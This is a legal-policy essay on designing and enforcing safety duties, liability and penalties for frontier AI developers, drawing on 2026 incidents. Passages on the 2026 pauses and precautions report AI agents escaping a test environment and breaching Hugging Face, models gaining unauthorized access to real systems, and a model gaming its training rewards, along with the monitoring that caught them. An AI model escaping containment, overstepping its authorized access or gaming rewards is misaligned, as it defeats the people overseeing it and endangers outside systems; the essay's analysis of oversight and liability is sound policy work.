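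## Keeping the duty demanding for the largest developers

A rich developer can't claim that it lacks the money for a precaution, but it can still argue that the precaution is disproportionate. It can count the sales it would lose by delaying a release as part of the cost, or show that its rivals are no more careful. If a law allows these arguments, it may require the least from the firms with the most capable models.

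### Lost sales and delay as costs

Suppose another month of testing would lower the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000, an expected benefit of $100 million. With a disproportion factor of ten, the law would require the tests at any cost up to $1 billion. A start-up that would lose $20 million in earnings by delaying its new model for that month would have to run them. A market leader that would lose $2 billion would be excused, although its model could do the same damage and would reach far more people.

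Existing law doesn't clearly prevent this result. Lord Justice Asquith's phrase "money, time or trouble" is wide enough to include delay, and HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis lets a firm count as a cost the business it loses by shutting a plant to install a safety measure. A drafter who wants a narrower meaning has to write it into the statute.

Much of what a developer loses by waiting is not a loss to society. If a customer signs in April instead of March, the developer loses a month's revenue, less the cost of serving that customer. If the customer goes to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses.

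A court should also consider that delay can hurt users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. If OpenAI had not used the model, Mozilla would have had to find those flaws some other way. In November 2026 OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers, which preserved much of the benefit to defenders without giving criminals easy access.

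A statute could define cost as what the developer spends on a precaution plus the benefits that users lose. This definition would exclude any sales, market share or technical lead that the developer loses to another developer. Developers would then give high estimates of the benefits lost to users, so the regulator should ask whether a restricted release would preserve most of those benefits.

### Falling behind a rival

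Developers also argue that pausing while others continue can make the world less safe. This argument is about risk, so defining cost narrowly doesn't exclude it.

Anthropic changed its own rules for this reason. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

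The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning at more length. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful firms set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress:

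- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if one careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then, but that is when competitive pressure is greatest, and a firm can consider a pause and decide against it.

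The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause with a similar effect. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but it becomes easier to meet once criminals can use the rival's model instead.

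These clauses make some sense in voluntary policies, because a company that binds only itself can't stop anyone else, but less sense under a statute that also binds its competitors. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers. Foreign developers remain a problem, because a country can stop them from selling a model within its borders but can't easily stop them from training it abroad. For severe risks, the rule that a developer must assess its model as though no rival offered the same help would still exclude clauses like OpenAI's.

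The American state laws contain no such rule, and they let a large developer rewrite its framework as long as it explains the change. Anthropic says it meets California's law through separate documents, so its February change didn't necessarily alter its legal duties. But none of the three laws expressly prevents a developer from putting a clause about competitors into the framework it must legally follow.

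A developer can also loosen a framework through how it interprets the text. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Safety experts claimed that the framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, an ability it said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown. Each side had some support in the text, which lists the requirement as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy but describes it as applying to any model with high capability in a tracked category. A statute that makes frameworks binding should let the regulator settle such ambiguities, and should require that they be resolved against the company that wrote the framework.

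### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, though no law required it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

In August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The Press Trust of India reported a further pause in September, after a model in training had reached the live internet.

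Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites the model as an example of holding back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. It adds that new requirements, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), slow the company's releases.

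Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After the July disclosures, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

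These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop part of its work and survive. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half from the second quarter to the third, when most of its pauses took place. Revenue growth over that period doesn't measure the full cost, because a pause in training mainly delays later models. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume, and they acted after embarrassing incidents. A firm that chose to pause for two weeks might still refuse a regulator's demand to pause for six months.

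Voluntary promises don't solve that problem. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers only those six large firms, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable. A signatory could abandon it if a rival pulls ahead, much as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

### Which precautions were known and affordable

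A firm can be at fault for omitting a precaution only if it knew, or should have known, of that precaution before the harm. The measures the two companies adopted or extended after July differ a good deal in this respect.

| Precaution | Known before July 2026? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stating in the prompt what the model may not do or access | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Verifying before each test that the environment is sealed | Yes | Staff time |
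| Monitoring every training and test run in which an advanced model uses tools | Yes, but OpenAI monitored only some runs | About 20% of the inference compute monitored |
| Blocking escape attempts in real time during tests | Partly; Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time | Not published |
| Cutting training systems off from the live internet | Yes | Part of OpenAI's "great cost and delays" |
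| Testing that reliably reveals severe misalignment before release | No | Unknown |

Developers have the least excuse for omitting the cheapest measures. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That configuration was wrong, and the prompt told the models that they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access.

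The case for wider monitoring is nearly as strong. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was not monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. If a set of tests uses $5 million of computing, monitoring that costs 20% as much adds $1 million. That is worth paying if it lowers the probability of a $1 billion loss by 1 in 1,000, or by 1 in 10,000 with a disproportion factor of ten.

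OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, using a system it had built after the incident, when it already understood what had happened. A simpler monitor from early 2026 might have done worse. In September, though, the new system flagged a different escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

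It would be unfair to blame either company for lacking the test in the table's last row. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science". But a developer that knows its tests may miss such behaviour has more reason to use existing containment and monitoring.

### When a few firms set the practice

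*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the law can treat common practice as evidence of adequate care or as the standard itself. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, common practice is just evidence, as in the tugboat case, but doctors and lawyers only have to follow an established custom of their profession, even if most of their colleagues reject it. Choi thinks this customary standard is arguably a better fit for AI, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about them. It would still catch obviously unacceptable practices.

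The July incidents are a strong argument against relying on custom. Anthropic largely depended on one layer of defence in its tests, and OpenAI now says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. If two leading developers have the same gap, a court that looks to custom may find each met the standard. Medicine has thousands of practitioners, many with no financial stake in defending a particular treatment, whereas most of the people who know the custom in frontier AI work for the companies a court would be judging.

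A statute should therefore treat common practice as evidence of what is possible, but never as a complete defence. Other developers' practice is more useful for showing that a developer could do more, because it will struggle to argue that a precaution is impracticable if another developer already takes it.

### When no precaution is adequate

A firm meets a duty to take reasonably practicable precautions once it has taken all of them. In Marshall v Gotham (1954), a rare flaw that inspection could not reveal caused a mine roof to fall and kill a worker. The House of Lords held that propping the whole roof was not reasonably practicable, and that the owner was not liable. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer whose model nobody knew how to make safe might have a better defence than a developer that had neglected a known safeguard.

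A drafter can avoid this by defining "precaution" to include delaying, restricting or abandoning the activity. A court would then have to decide whether the cost of stopping was grossly disproportionate to the danger. If the danger were severe enough, the statute could prohibit the developer from proceeding without weighing that cost, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done where an unreasonable risk remained. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to proceed only if they judge their models' systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria for that judgment themselves.

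OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before reaching that level. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra had already reached that level, and it was still planning the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and described it as requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to vetted customers, so even the framework's highest danger level doesn't automatically stop a release.

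A legal duty to pause work on an unsafe model should specify which events trigger the pause, such as a failed containment test, and which activities have to stop. A ban on all use of a dangerous model would also prevent the experiments that might make it safer. OpenAI moved its safety research to secure systems first for a similar reason. The statute also has to specify who decides when work can resume, because commercial pressure will influence the decision if the developer makes it alone.

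One of OpenAI's new procedures handles uncertainty well. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A statute could apply this principle to whole training runs, requiring developers to pause if they can't establish within some longer period that a warning is a false alarm.

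Even withholding a trained model doesn't remove all risk, since thieves could still copy it and the developer's own staff may still use it. Stopping is safest before training, but that is when the developer knows least about what the model will be able to do.

### Drafting tools and their drawbacks

**Minimum duties that no cost can excuse** would stop developers from arguing that those duties are disproportionate. The largest developers could, for example, be required to monitor every run in which an advanced model uses tools. But a fixed list can become outdated or create false confidence. If a statute in early 2026 had required a sealed test environment, OpenAI might have complied with it even though its agents escaped, because they used a vulnerability that nobody had known about. A minimum duty should therefore add to the general duty to take adequate steps, so that meeting it isn't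 a complete defence.

In British employment law, one extra word has made a duty stricter. Since October 2026, employers have had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their workers. The previous duty required only "reasonable steps". An employer that takes nine reasonable steps and omits a tenth may have met the old duty but not the new one. Employers could already use "all reasonable steps" as a defence in discrimination cases. In Allay v Gehlen (2021), an employer had trained its staff, but an appeal tribunal agreed that the training had become stale and that refreshing it was a further reasonable step. By the same logic, an AI developer under such a duty couldn't rely on tests of last year's model.

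The drawback of requiring reasonable steps is that, after an accident, somebody can nearly always think of another step that would have been reasonable. A developer that fears this may take many small, well-documented steps and neglect the difficult ones. "Reasonable" also leaves room for arguments about cost, so the duty still needs a definition of cost.

Counting the whole corporate group's resources, as courts do under American disability law, prevents a rich parent company from avoiding a more demanding duty by developing AI through a poor subsidiary. But a poor developer could then argue that it can't afford the precautions, so the statute could say that, for severe risks, a developer's resources may raise what the duty requires but never lower it. A parent could still refuse to fund its subsidiary, so the duty should bind the parent too.

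A duty to follow the **best available practice** addresses the problem of weak industry custom. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 applies this approach to factories by basing permit conditions on the "best available techniques" that are economically and technically viable in the industry concerned. Viability is judged for the industry as a whole, so one factory's weak finances are no excuse. Anthropic's policy includes a milder version. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection and Anthropic could match it at comparable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

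This duty could discourage developers from telling one another about safeguards, since whatever one firm discloses may become compulsory for all. The richest firm could also establish a practice that only it can afford. A regulator could reduce both problems by inspecting developers' practices in confidence and publishing a list of those that others must adopt or match within six months. The regulator would need enough expertise to distinguish better safeguards from merely more expensive ones.

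The law can also put the burden of justifying an omission on the developer, as British safety law already does in prosecutions. This suits AI because the developer has most of the evidence. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. It proposes legal presumptions about the dangers of AI, which a developer could rebut with, for example, published analyses of a model's behaviour and independent tests.

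However, large companies are good at writing justifications, and a regulator might receive thousands of persuasive pages. The requirement works best when the developer has to give its reasons before it acts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing, before the July test, why this model didn't need monitoring. The actual reason was apparently that the company underestimated the model's capabilities, and an inspector could have asked for the test results behind that estimate.

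### Strict liability as the main alternative

All these tools are meant to improve judgments about which precautions are reasonable. Strict liability makes that judgment unnecessary, because a firm must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, such as blasting with dynamite.

Strict liability also affects whether a firm carries on an activity at all, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a model would earn a $50 million profit and cause $100 million of expected harm, and a $20 million precaution would reduce the harm to $60 million. Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution, owes nothing for the remaining harm, and releases the model for a profit of $30 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay for the remaining $60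 million of harm. Releasing the model would then lose $30 million, so the developer withholds it, and no court has to decide whether doing so was reasonable.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is ultrahazardous because developers themselves describe risks to digital infrastructure that no safeguard can fully remove. Under strict liability, judges and juries wouldn't have to interpret the latest research to decide what care was adequate. He suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might each be liable for all the harm from testing or using the model. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for risks of injury and property damage, so it may not cover stolen data or financial loss unless a legislature extends it.

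The campaign group that drafted the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) wants states to legislate. Its model bill, published in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
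- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count if they occur in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and whose model could cause such harm. The 10^26 figure is in brackets, and a state could change it. The bill has no revenue threshold. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then recover a share from the others. If a start-up that qualified as a frontier developer modified Meta's model and caused a disaster, the victims could collect the full amount from Meta.

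The bill exempts ordinary users, universities and companies that only build products on a model, and it voids contracts that make these groups cover a frontier developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Strict liability removes that burden, though victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

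Foresight still matters under the bill, since a developer that publishes its weights is liable for later uses only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable" and occurred within five years of release. The harm thresholds also leave a large gap in liability. The Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen outside the bill, because Porcaro describes the data compromise known by late July as "fairly benign". A developer could have many such near misses without being liable, whereas a positive duty lets a regulator act on the first.

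Another objection, from Choi, is that strict liability is supposed to make firms use their superior knowledge to prevent harm cheaply, but only penalizes developers if they don't know how. Anthropic's description of alignment as unsettled science suggests that he is partly right. But a developer that can't reduce a danger can still decline to create it, as in the example of the withheld model, and Choi accepts that strict liability suits critics who think AI isn't ready for public release. He prefers negligence because it examines how people designed, tested and maintained a system. He also notes that American courts have tended to retreat from strict liability towards negligence, partly because they see the results as fairer.

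Strict liability can also deter too much. A developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit, since users of a useful medical model, for example, gain more from it than they pay. The developer might therefore withhold a model whose benefits exceed its harms.

The more serious problem is that damages come after the harm. Although they can pay to rebuild a data centre, they can't undo a hundred deaths, and even Anthropic's $146.6 billion wouldn't cover a loss of $1 trillion. The bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse", particularly since society depends on developers to discover the risks. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce those risks beforehand.

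A state could combine the model bill's strict liability with a positive duty, because the bill leaves other claims and regulators' powers intact. The duty would prevent harm that money can't repair, and strict liability would give the largest developers a reason to go beyond what a regulator knew to require. The combination would fail if compliance with the duty protected a developer from liability. OpenAI has supported a bill that would move in that direction, Illinois's SB 3444. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would limit developers' liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that caused a catastrophe through carelessness could then avoid paying for it by publishing those reports.

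## Proving a breach and setting the penalty

A demanding duty has little effect if the regulator can't prove a breach, or if the fine is less than the cost of the precaution. A breach is harder to prove when the standard varies with each firm, because the regulator must show what the firm accused should have done.

### What the regulator has to prove

Suppose a developer with 60 staff lets its models use the internet during tests and doesn't monitor the tests. If the law requires every developer to monitor such tests, the regulator can prove a breach from the test logs. If the law requires reasonably practicable precautions, the regulator may also have to show that the danger was foreseeable, that monitoring was available and that its cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the law also takes account of resources, the parties will argue about how much money, computing power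 and staff time the developer had to spare at the time.

A regulator should also have to say which precaution the firm omitted. In Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales (2010), a farm manager died when his all-terrain vehicle overturned on a steep slope. The prosecutor charged the farm's owners with failing to ensure his safety but didn't identify the measures they should have taken. Australia's High Court quashed the convictions, partly because the owners couldn't show that a measure was impracticable without knowing which measure the prosecutor meant. An AI regulator will often struggle to name the missing precaution until it has seen the developer's internal records.

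### Risk assessments, frameworks and codes as evidence

Written risk assessments supply some of those records. Under the Australian Government's September draft of the digital duty of care, a provider breached the duty if it failed either to assess its risks or to take effective measures to address them. The assessment had to state how long the provider expected each measure to work. If a chatbot company wrote in March that a filter would work until June, and still relied on it in November, its assessment would be strong evidence against it.

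But a firm that describes its dangers honestly creates evidence for the prosecution, so its lawyers may prefer a vague assessment. A statute could reduce this problem by setting a higher penalty for a missing or misleading assessment than for an honest one that proved wrong.

Published safety frameworks make some breaches easier to prove. California's SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that doesn't comply with its own framework, so the state can compare what the developer promised with what it did. But the most precise framework carries the most legal risk. A developer that promises to repeat its cyber tests every three months is in breach if it misses one, while a developer that promises tests "as appropriate" almost never is. The regulator should be able to require dates, named tests and numerical limits.

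Codes of practice can help prove either compliance or a breach. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a provider that adopts all the recommended measures counts as complying, which gives small firms certainty. Under section 17 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, ignoring an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecution proves that an employer ignored a relevant part of the code, the court must find a breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law some other way.

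For AI, the first approach suits small developers and moderate risks. Applying it to the largest developers is riskier, because one that followed an outdated code would be safe from prosecution. The second approach gives the regulator a simple case to prove without protecting a firm that knew the code was out of date.

### Outside auditors

Under two California bills, auditors would supply some of the evidence. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. AB 1405 is the safer model for evidence because it regulates the auditor without giving the audited firm protection.

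An auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

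The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is safe. But an AI law could copy all the changes by having the regulator choose the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and repeat a sample of the tests.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Under British safety law, once the prosecution has established that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more (section 40 of the 1974 Act). It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, so a court should acquit if it finds the employer's explanation even slightly more likely than not to be true.

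The prosecution may not have to prove much. In R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's air-conditioning equipment. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only that the public was exposed to a possible danger, even if nobody had inhaled the bacteria. By analogy, an AI regulator would have to prove only that a dangerous model could have reached the internet from its test environment. The developer would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more to contain the model.

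In R v Davies (2002), a defendant argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld the section, partly because employers choose to enter a regulated activity and should know what precautions they considered. Both reasons apply to frontier developers. Australia's model workplace law leaves the burden with the prosecution, so copying its definition of "reasonably practicable" would not shift the burden to the defendant, as British law does.

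Reversing the burden of proof is particularly useful if a developer's duty depends on its resources. A developer that says it could not afford a precaution would have to produce its accounts, its investors' commitments and its computing contracts, all of which it already has. Small developers have fewer lawyers and worse records, which would make this harder for them. The regulator could give them a standard form for recording each precaution they considered and rejected, what it would have cost and why they rejected it. The form would help them only if they completed it before the incident.

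### When a flexible standard is too vague to punish

A law that punishes firms has to give them fair notice of what it requires. American courts tolerate more vagueness in business rules with civil penalties than in ordinary criminal law. FTC v. Wyndham (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a statute that prohibits "unfair" practices without specifying security measures, and Wyndham argued that it had not been told which measures the law required. An appeals court let the case proceed because the company could have known, especially after the second break-in, that a court would weigh the cost of better security against the likely harm.

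Three years later the FTC lost a similar case. It had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program. Another appeals court held that the order was unenforceable because it didn't tell the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. Courts can therefore uphold a general standard in a statute but find it too vague in an order to a particular firm.

Scaling the standard by size makes it harder for developers to predict what the law requires. A developer with 60 staff knows its resources, but not how much a court will expect from a firm that size. In Cantoni v France (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law may be somewhat uncertain if a business could have taken legal advice. A large company can buy better advice, so it can learn more than a start-up from the same wording. Guidance with examples for firms of different sizes would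 reduce start-ups' disadvantage.

Under Australia's September draft, the eSafety Commissioner could also order a firm to take specified action to prevent future breaches if she reasonably believed it was breaching the digital duty. Disobeying the order would carry the same maximum penalty as breaching the duty. The firm would know exactly what it had to do, and the regulator could prove disobedience without debating reasonableness. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* describes a graduated approach in which services first get a chance to fix their systems, then may face measures ranging from formal warnings and audits to court penalties.

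If every firm gets a warning first, it faces no penalty for its first breach. That may be acceptable for a confusing complaints page, but it is a bad rule for a developer that leaves a dangerous model's weights unprotected, because the weights may be stolen during that first breach. The regulator should be able to seek an immediate penalty when a firm fails to take a precaution that official guidance had already named for a severe risk.

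The higher the maximum penalty, the more precisely the law should define the breach, because high penalties make vagueness more harmful. WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* quotes the American ambassador, David Brat, who warned that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech. He was defending American companies, but firms do tend to avoid even lawful conduct when they can't tell what the law prohibits. An AI developer, for example, might make its model refuse ordinary questions about medicine or computer security.

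### The maximum penalties compared

The table applies each maximum penalty to a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue and to a start-up with revenue of 10 million in the currency each law uses. It assumes that all the large developer's revenue counts.

| Law | Maximum for a company | Developer with $65bn | Start-up with 10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1.95bn | €15m, or 150% of revenue |
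| EU AI Act, art 99 (high-risk systems) | 3% or €15m, whichever is higher; for SMEs, whichever is lower | $1.95bn | €300,000, or 3% |
| Australia's digital duty of care | 5% of global turnover or A$109.2m, whichever is greater | $3.25bn | A$109.2m, or 1,092% |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18m, whichever is greater | $6.5bn | £18m, or 180% |
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation, large developers only | $1m, or 0.0015% | None |
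| New York RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones, large developers only | $1m to $3m, or up to 0.0046% | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Anyone who needs the Illinois maximum should take it from the enacted text, because it may differ from New York's.

WPXI reports that the Australian government originally proposed a maximum of A$109 million, and that late amendments by the Greens raised it to 5% of global revenue. For the large developer in the table, this made the maximum about 45 times as large. Goel gives the original sum as A$109.2 million, which matches the 60,000 penalty units in the September draft. A unit is worth A$364, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), and Australian law multiplies civil penalties by five for companies. Australian workplace safety law doesn't set its maximums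 as a percentage of revenue. The highest of its three main maximums for a company is A$17.72 million, according to Comcare's *Increased WHS Act monetary penalties for 2026–27* (2026).

SB 53's $1 million penalty is about eight minutes of revenue for the developer in the table. The total could be much higher if a court counted many violations, but the act has no rule for counting them. If a developer promised to monitor its tests and then ran a thousand without monitoring, a court might find one violation or a thousand. A drafter should specify whether each day, test or model counts as a separate violation.

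SB 53 also requires small developers to report critical incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A small developer that conceals the theft of its model therefore faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to report it.

In the first four rows, the fixed sum matters only to smaller firms. The EU's €15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any provider with turnover below €500 million, and the Australian sum exceeds 5% for any company with turnover below about A$2.2 billion. These are maximums, and a court or regulator would normally fine a start-up much less. The AI Act requires the Commission to set proportionate fines and to take account of commitments a provider has made under the Code of Practice. Still, the maximum alone may frighten a founder, as it seems to have frightened the operator of the London cycling forum.

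Article 99 avoids this by capping fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two maximums, but the lower cap applies only to fines under that article. It therefore covers a small firm that sells biased recruitment software but not one that trains a general-purpose model.

Extending the lower maximum to frontier models would be a mistake. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales can count as a small firm, and 3% of its revenue would be zero. Only the higher fixed sum would allow a fine. A better rule for such firms would set the maximum as a share of revenue or of available funds, whichever is greater.

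### Whether the penalty exceeds the saving

A firm that cares only about money will take a precaution if

p × F > S,

where p is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the omission, F is the fine and S is what the firm saves by omitting the precaution. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose the large developer would save $40 million a year by omitting a program of evaluations and security, and has a 10% chance of getting caught. To deter this, the fine must exceed $400 million. The EU's maximum of $1.95 billion is easily enough, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations to outweigh the savings.

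A breach is harder to deter when complying would mean delaying a release. If a month's delay would cost the developer $2 billion, the EU maximum fine would be too small to deter a breach even if detection were certain. A fine at the British percentage would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded about 31%, and one at the Australian percentage only if that chance exceeded about 62%. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, so the required chance of detection would usually be higher.

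A penalty tied to the firm's gain works better in such cases. Australian Competition Law's *Increased penalties under CCA* describes the higher maximum penalties that Australia introduced in March 2026 for breaches of competition and consumer law. A company can be fined up to A$100 million or three times the benefit it obtained, whichever is greater. If the court can't value the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover instead. A fine of three times the gain deters firms of any size whenever the chance of detection exceeds one third. An AI law could use the same multiple, though experts would argue at length over the value of a month's lead over a rival.

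Suppose a start-up with €10 million in revenue and €12 million in assets would save €2 million by skipping tests. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed €20 million to deter it, but the start-up can pay only €12 million. Its expected loss is therefore €1.2 million, which is less than it saves. Raising the maximum fine wouldn't change this, so the regulator has to raise the chance of detection above one in six, for instance by inspecting small developers before each release. Under the lower maximum in Article 99, the start-up would gain by skipping the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

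The condition leaves out other consequences of a breach. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost either firm more than the fine. Customers may also leave, but regulators can't rely on that, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing after the incidents of July 2026.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed judgment-proof firms, which don't have enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. Because such a firm can lose no more than its assets, it takes too little care and may carry on activities it should abandon.

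Suppose a $2 million precaution lowers the probability of a $10 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It prevents $10 million of expected loss, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, however, a developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $50,000. A developer would need at least $2 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

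A negligence rule works somewhat better, as Shavell showed, because a careful firm owes nothing. A developer that takes the precaution avoids a 3 in 1,000 chance of losing everything, and avoiding that risk is worth $2 million to a firm with about $667 million. The developer with $50 million still skips the precaution.

Liability has the least effect on small developers, which strengthens the case against exempting them from duties to prevent harm. A firm's assets also limit fines, because a regulator can't collect €15 million from a firm with €12 million. But a regulator can order a firm to stop work before any harm occurs, whatever the firm's assets.

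The argument is about assets, so it applies less to small firms that are rich. In this example, the laboratory with $3 billion from investors has enough to lose. The argument also assumes that owners care only about money, whereas many founders would be horrified to cause a disaster. But a legislature can't know in advance which founders those are.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments require drivers to carry insurance partly because many could not pay for a serious accident. If AI developers had to insure against the whole $10 billion, an insurer that could check whether a developer had taken the $2 million precaution would charge up to $10 million less to one that had. A developer would then take the precaution, however few assets it had.

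The insurer must be able to see what the developer does. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers know how to inspect a warehouse's sprinklers, but they have little experience judging whether a model might escape its test environment.

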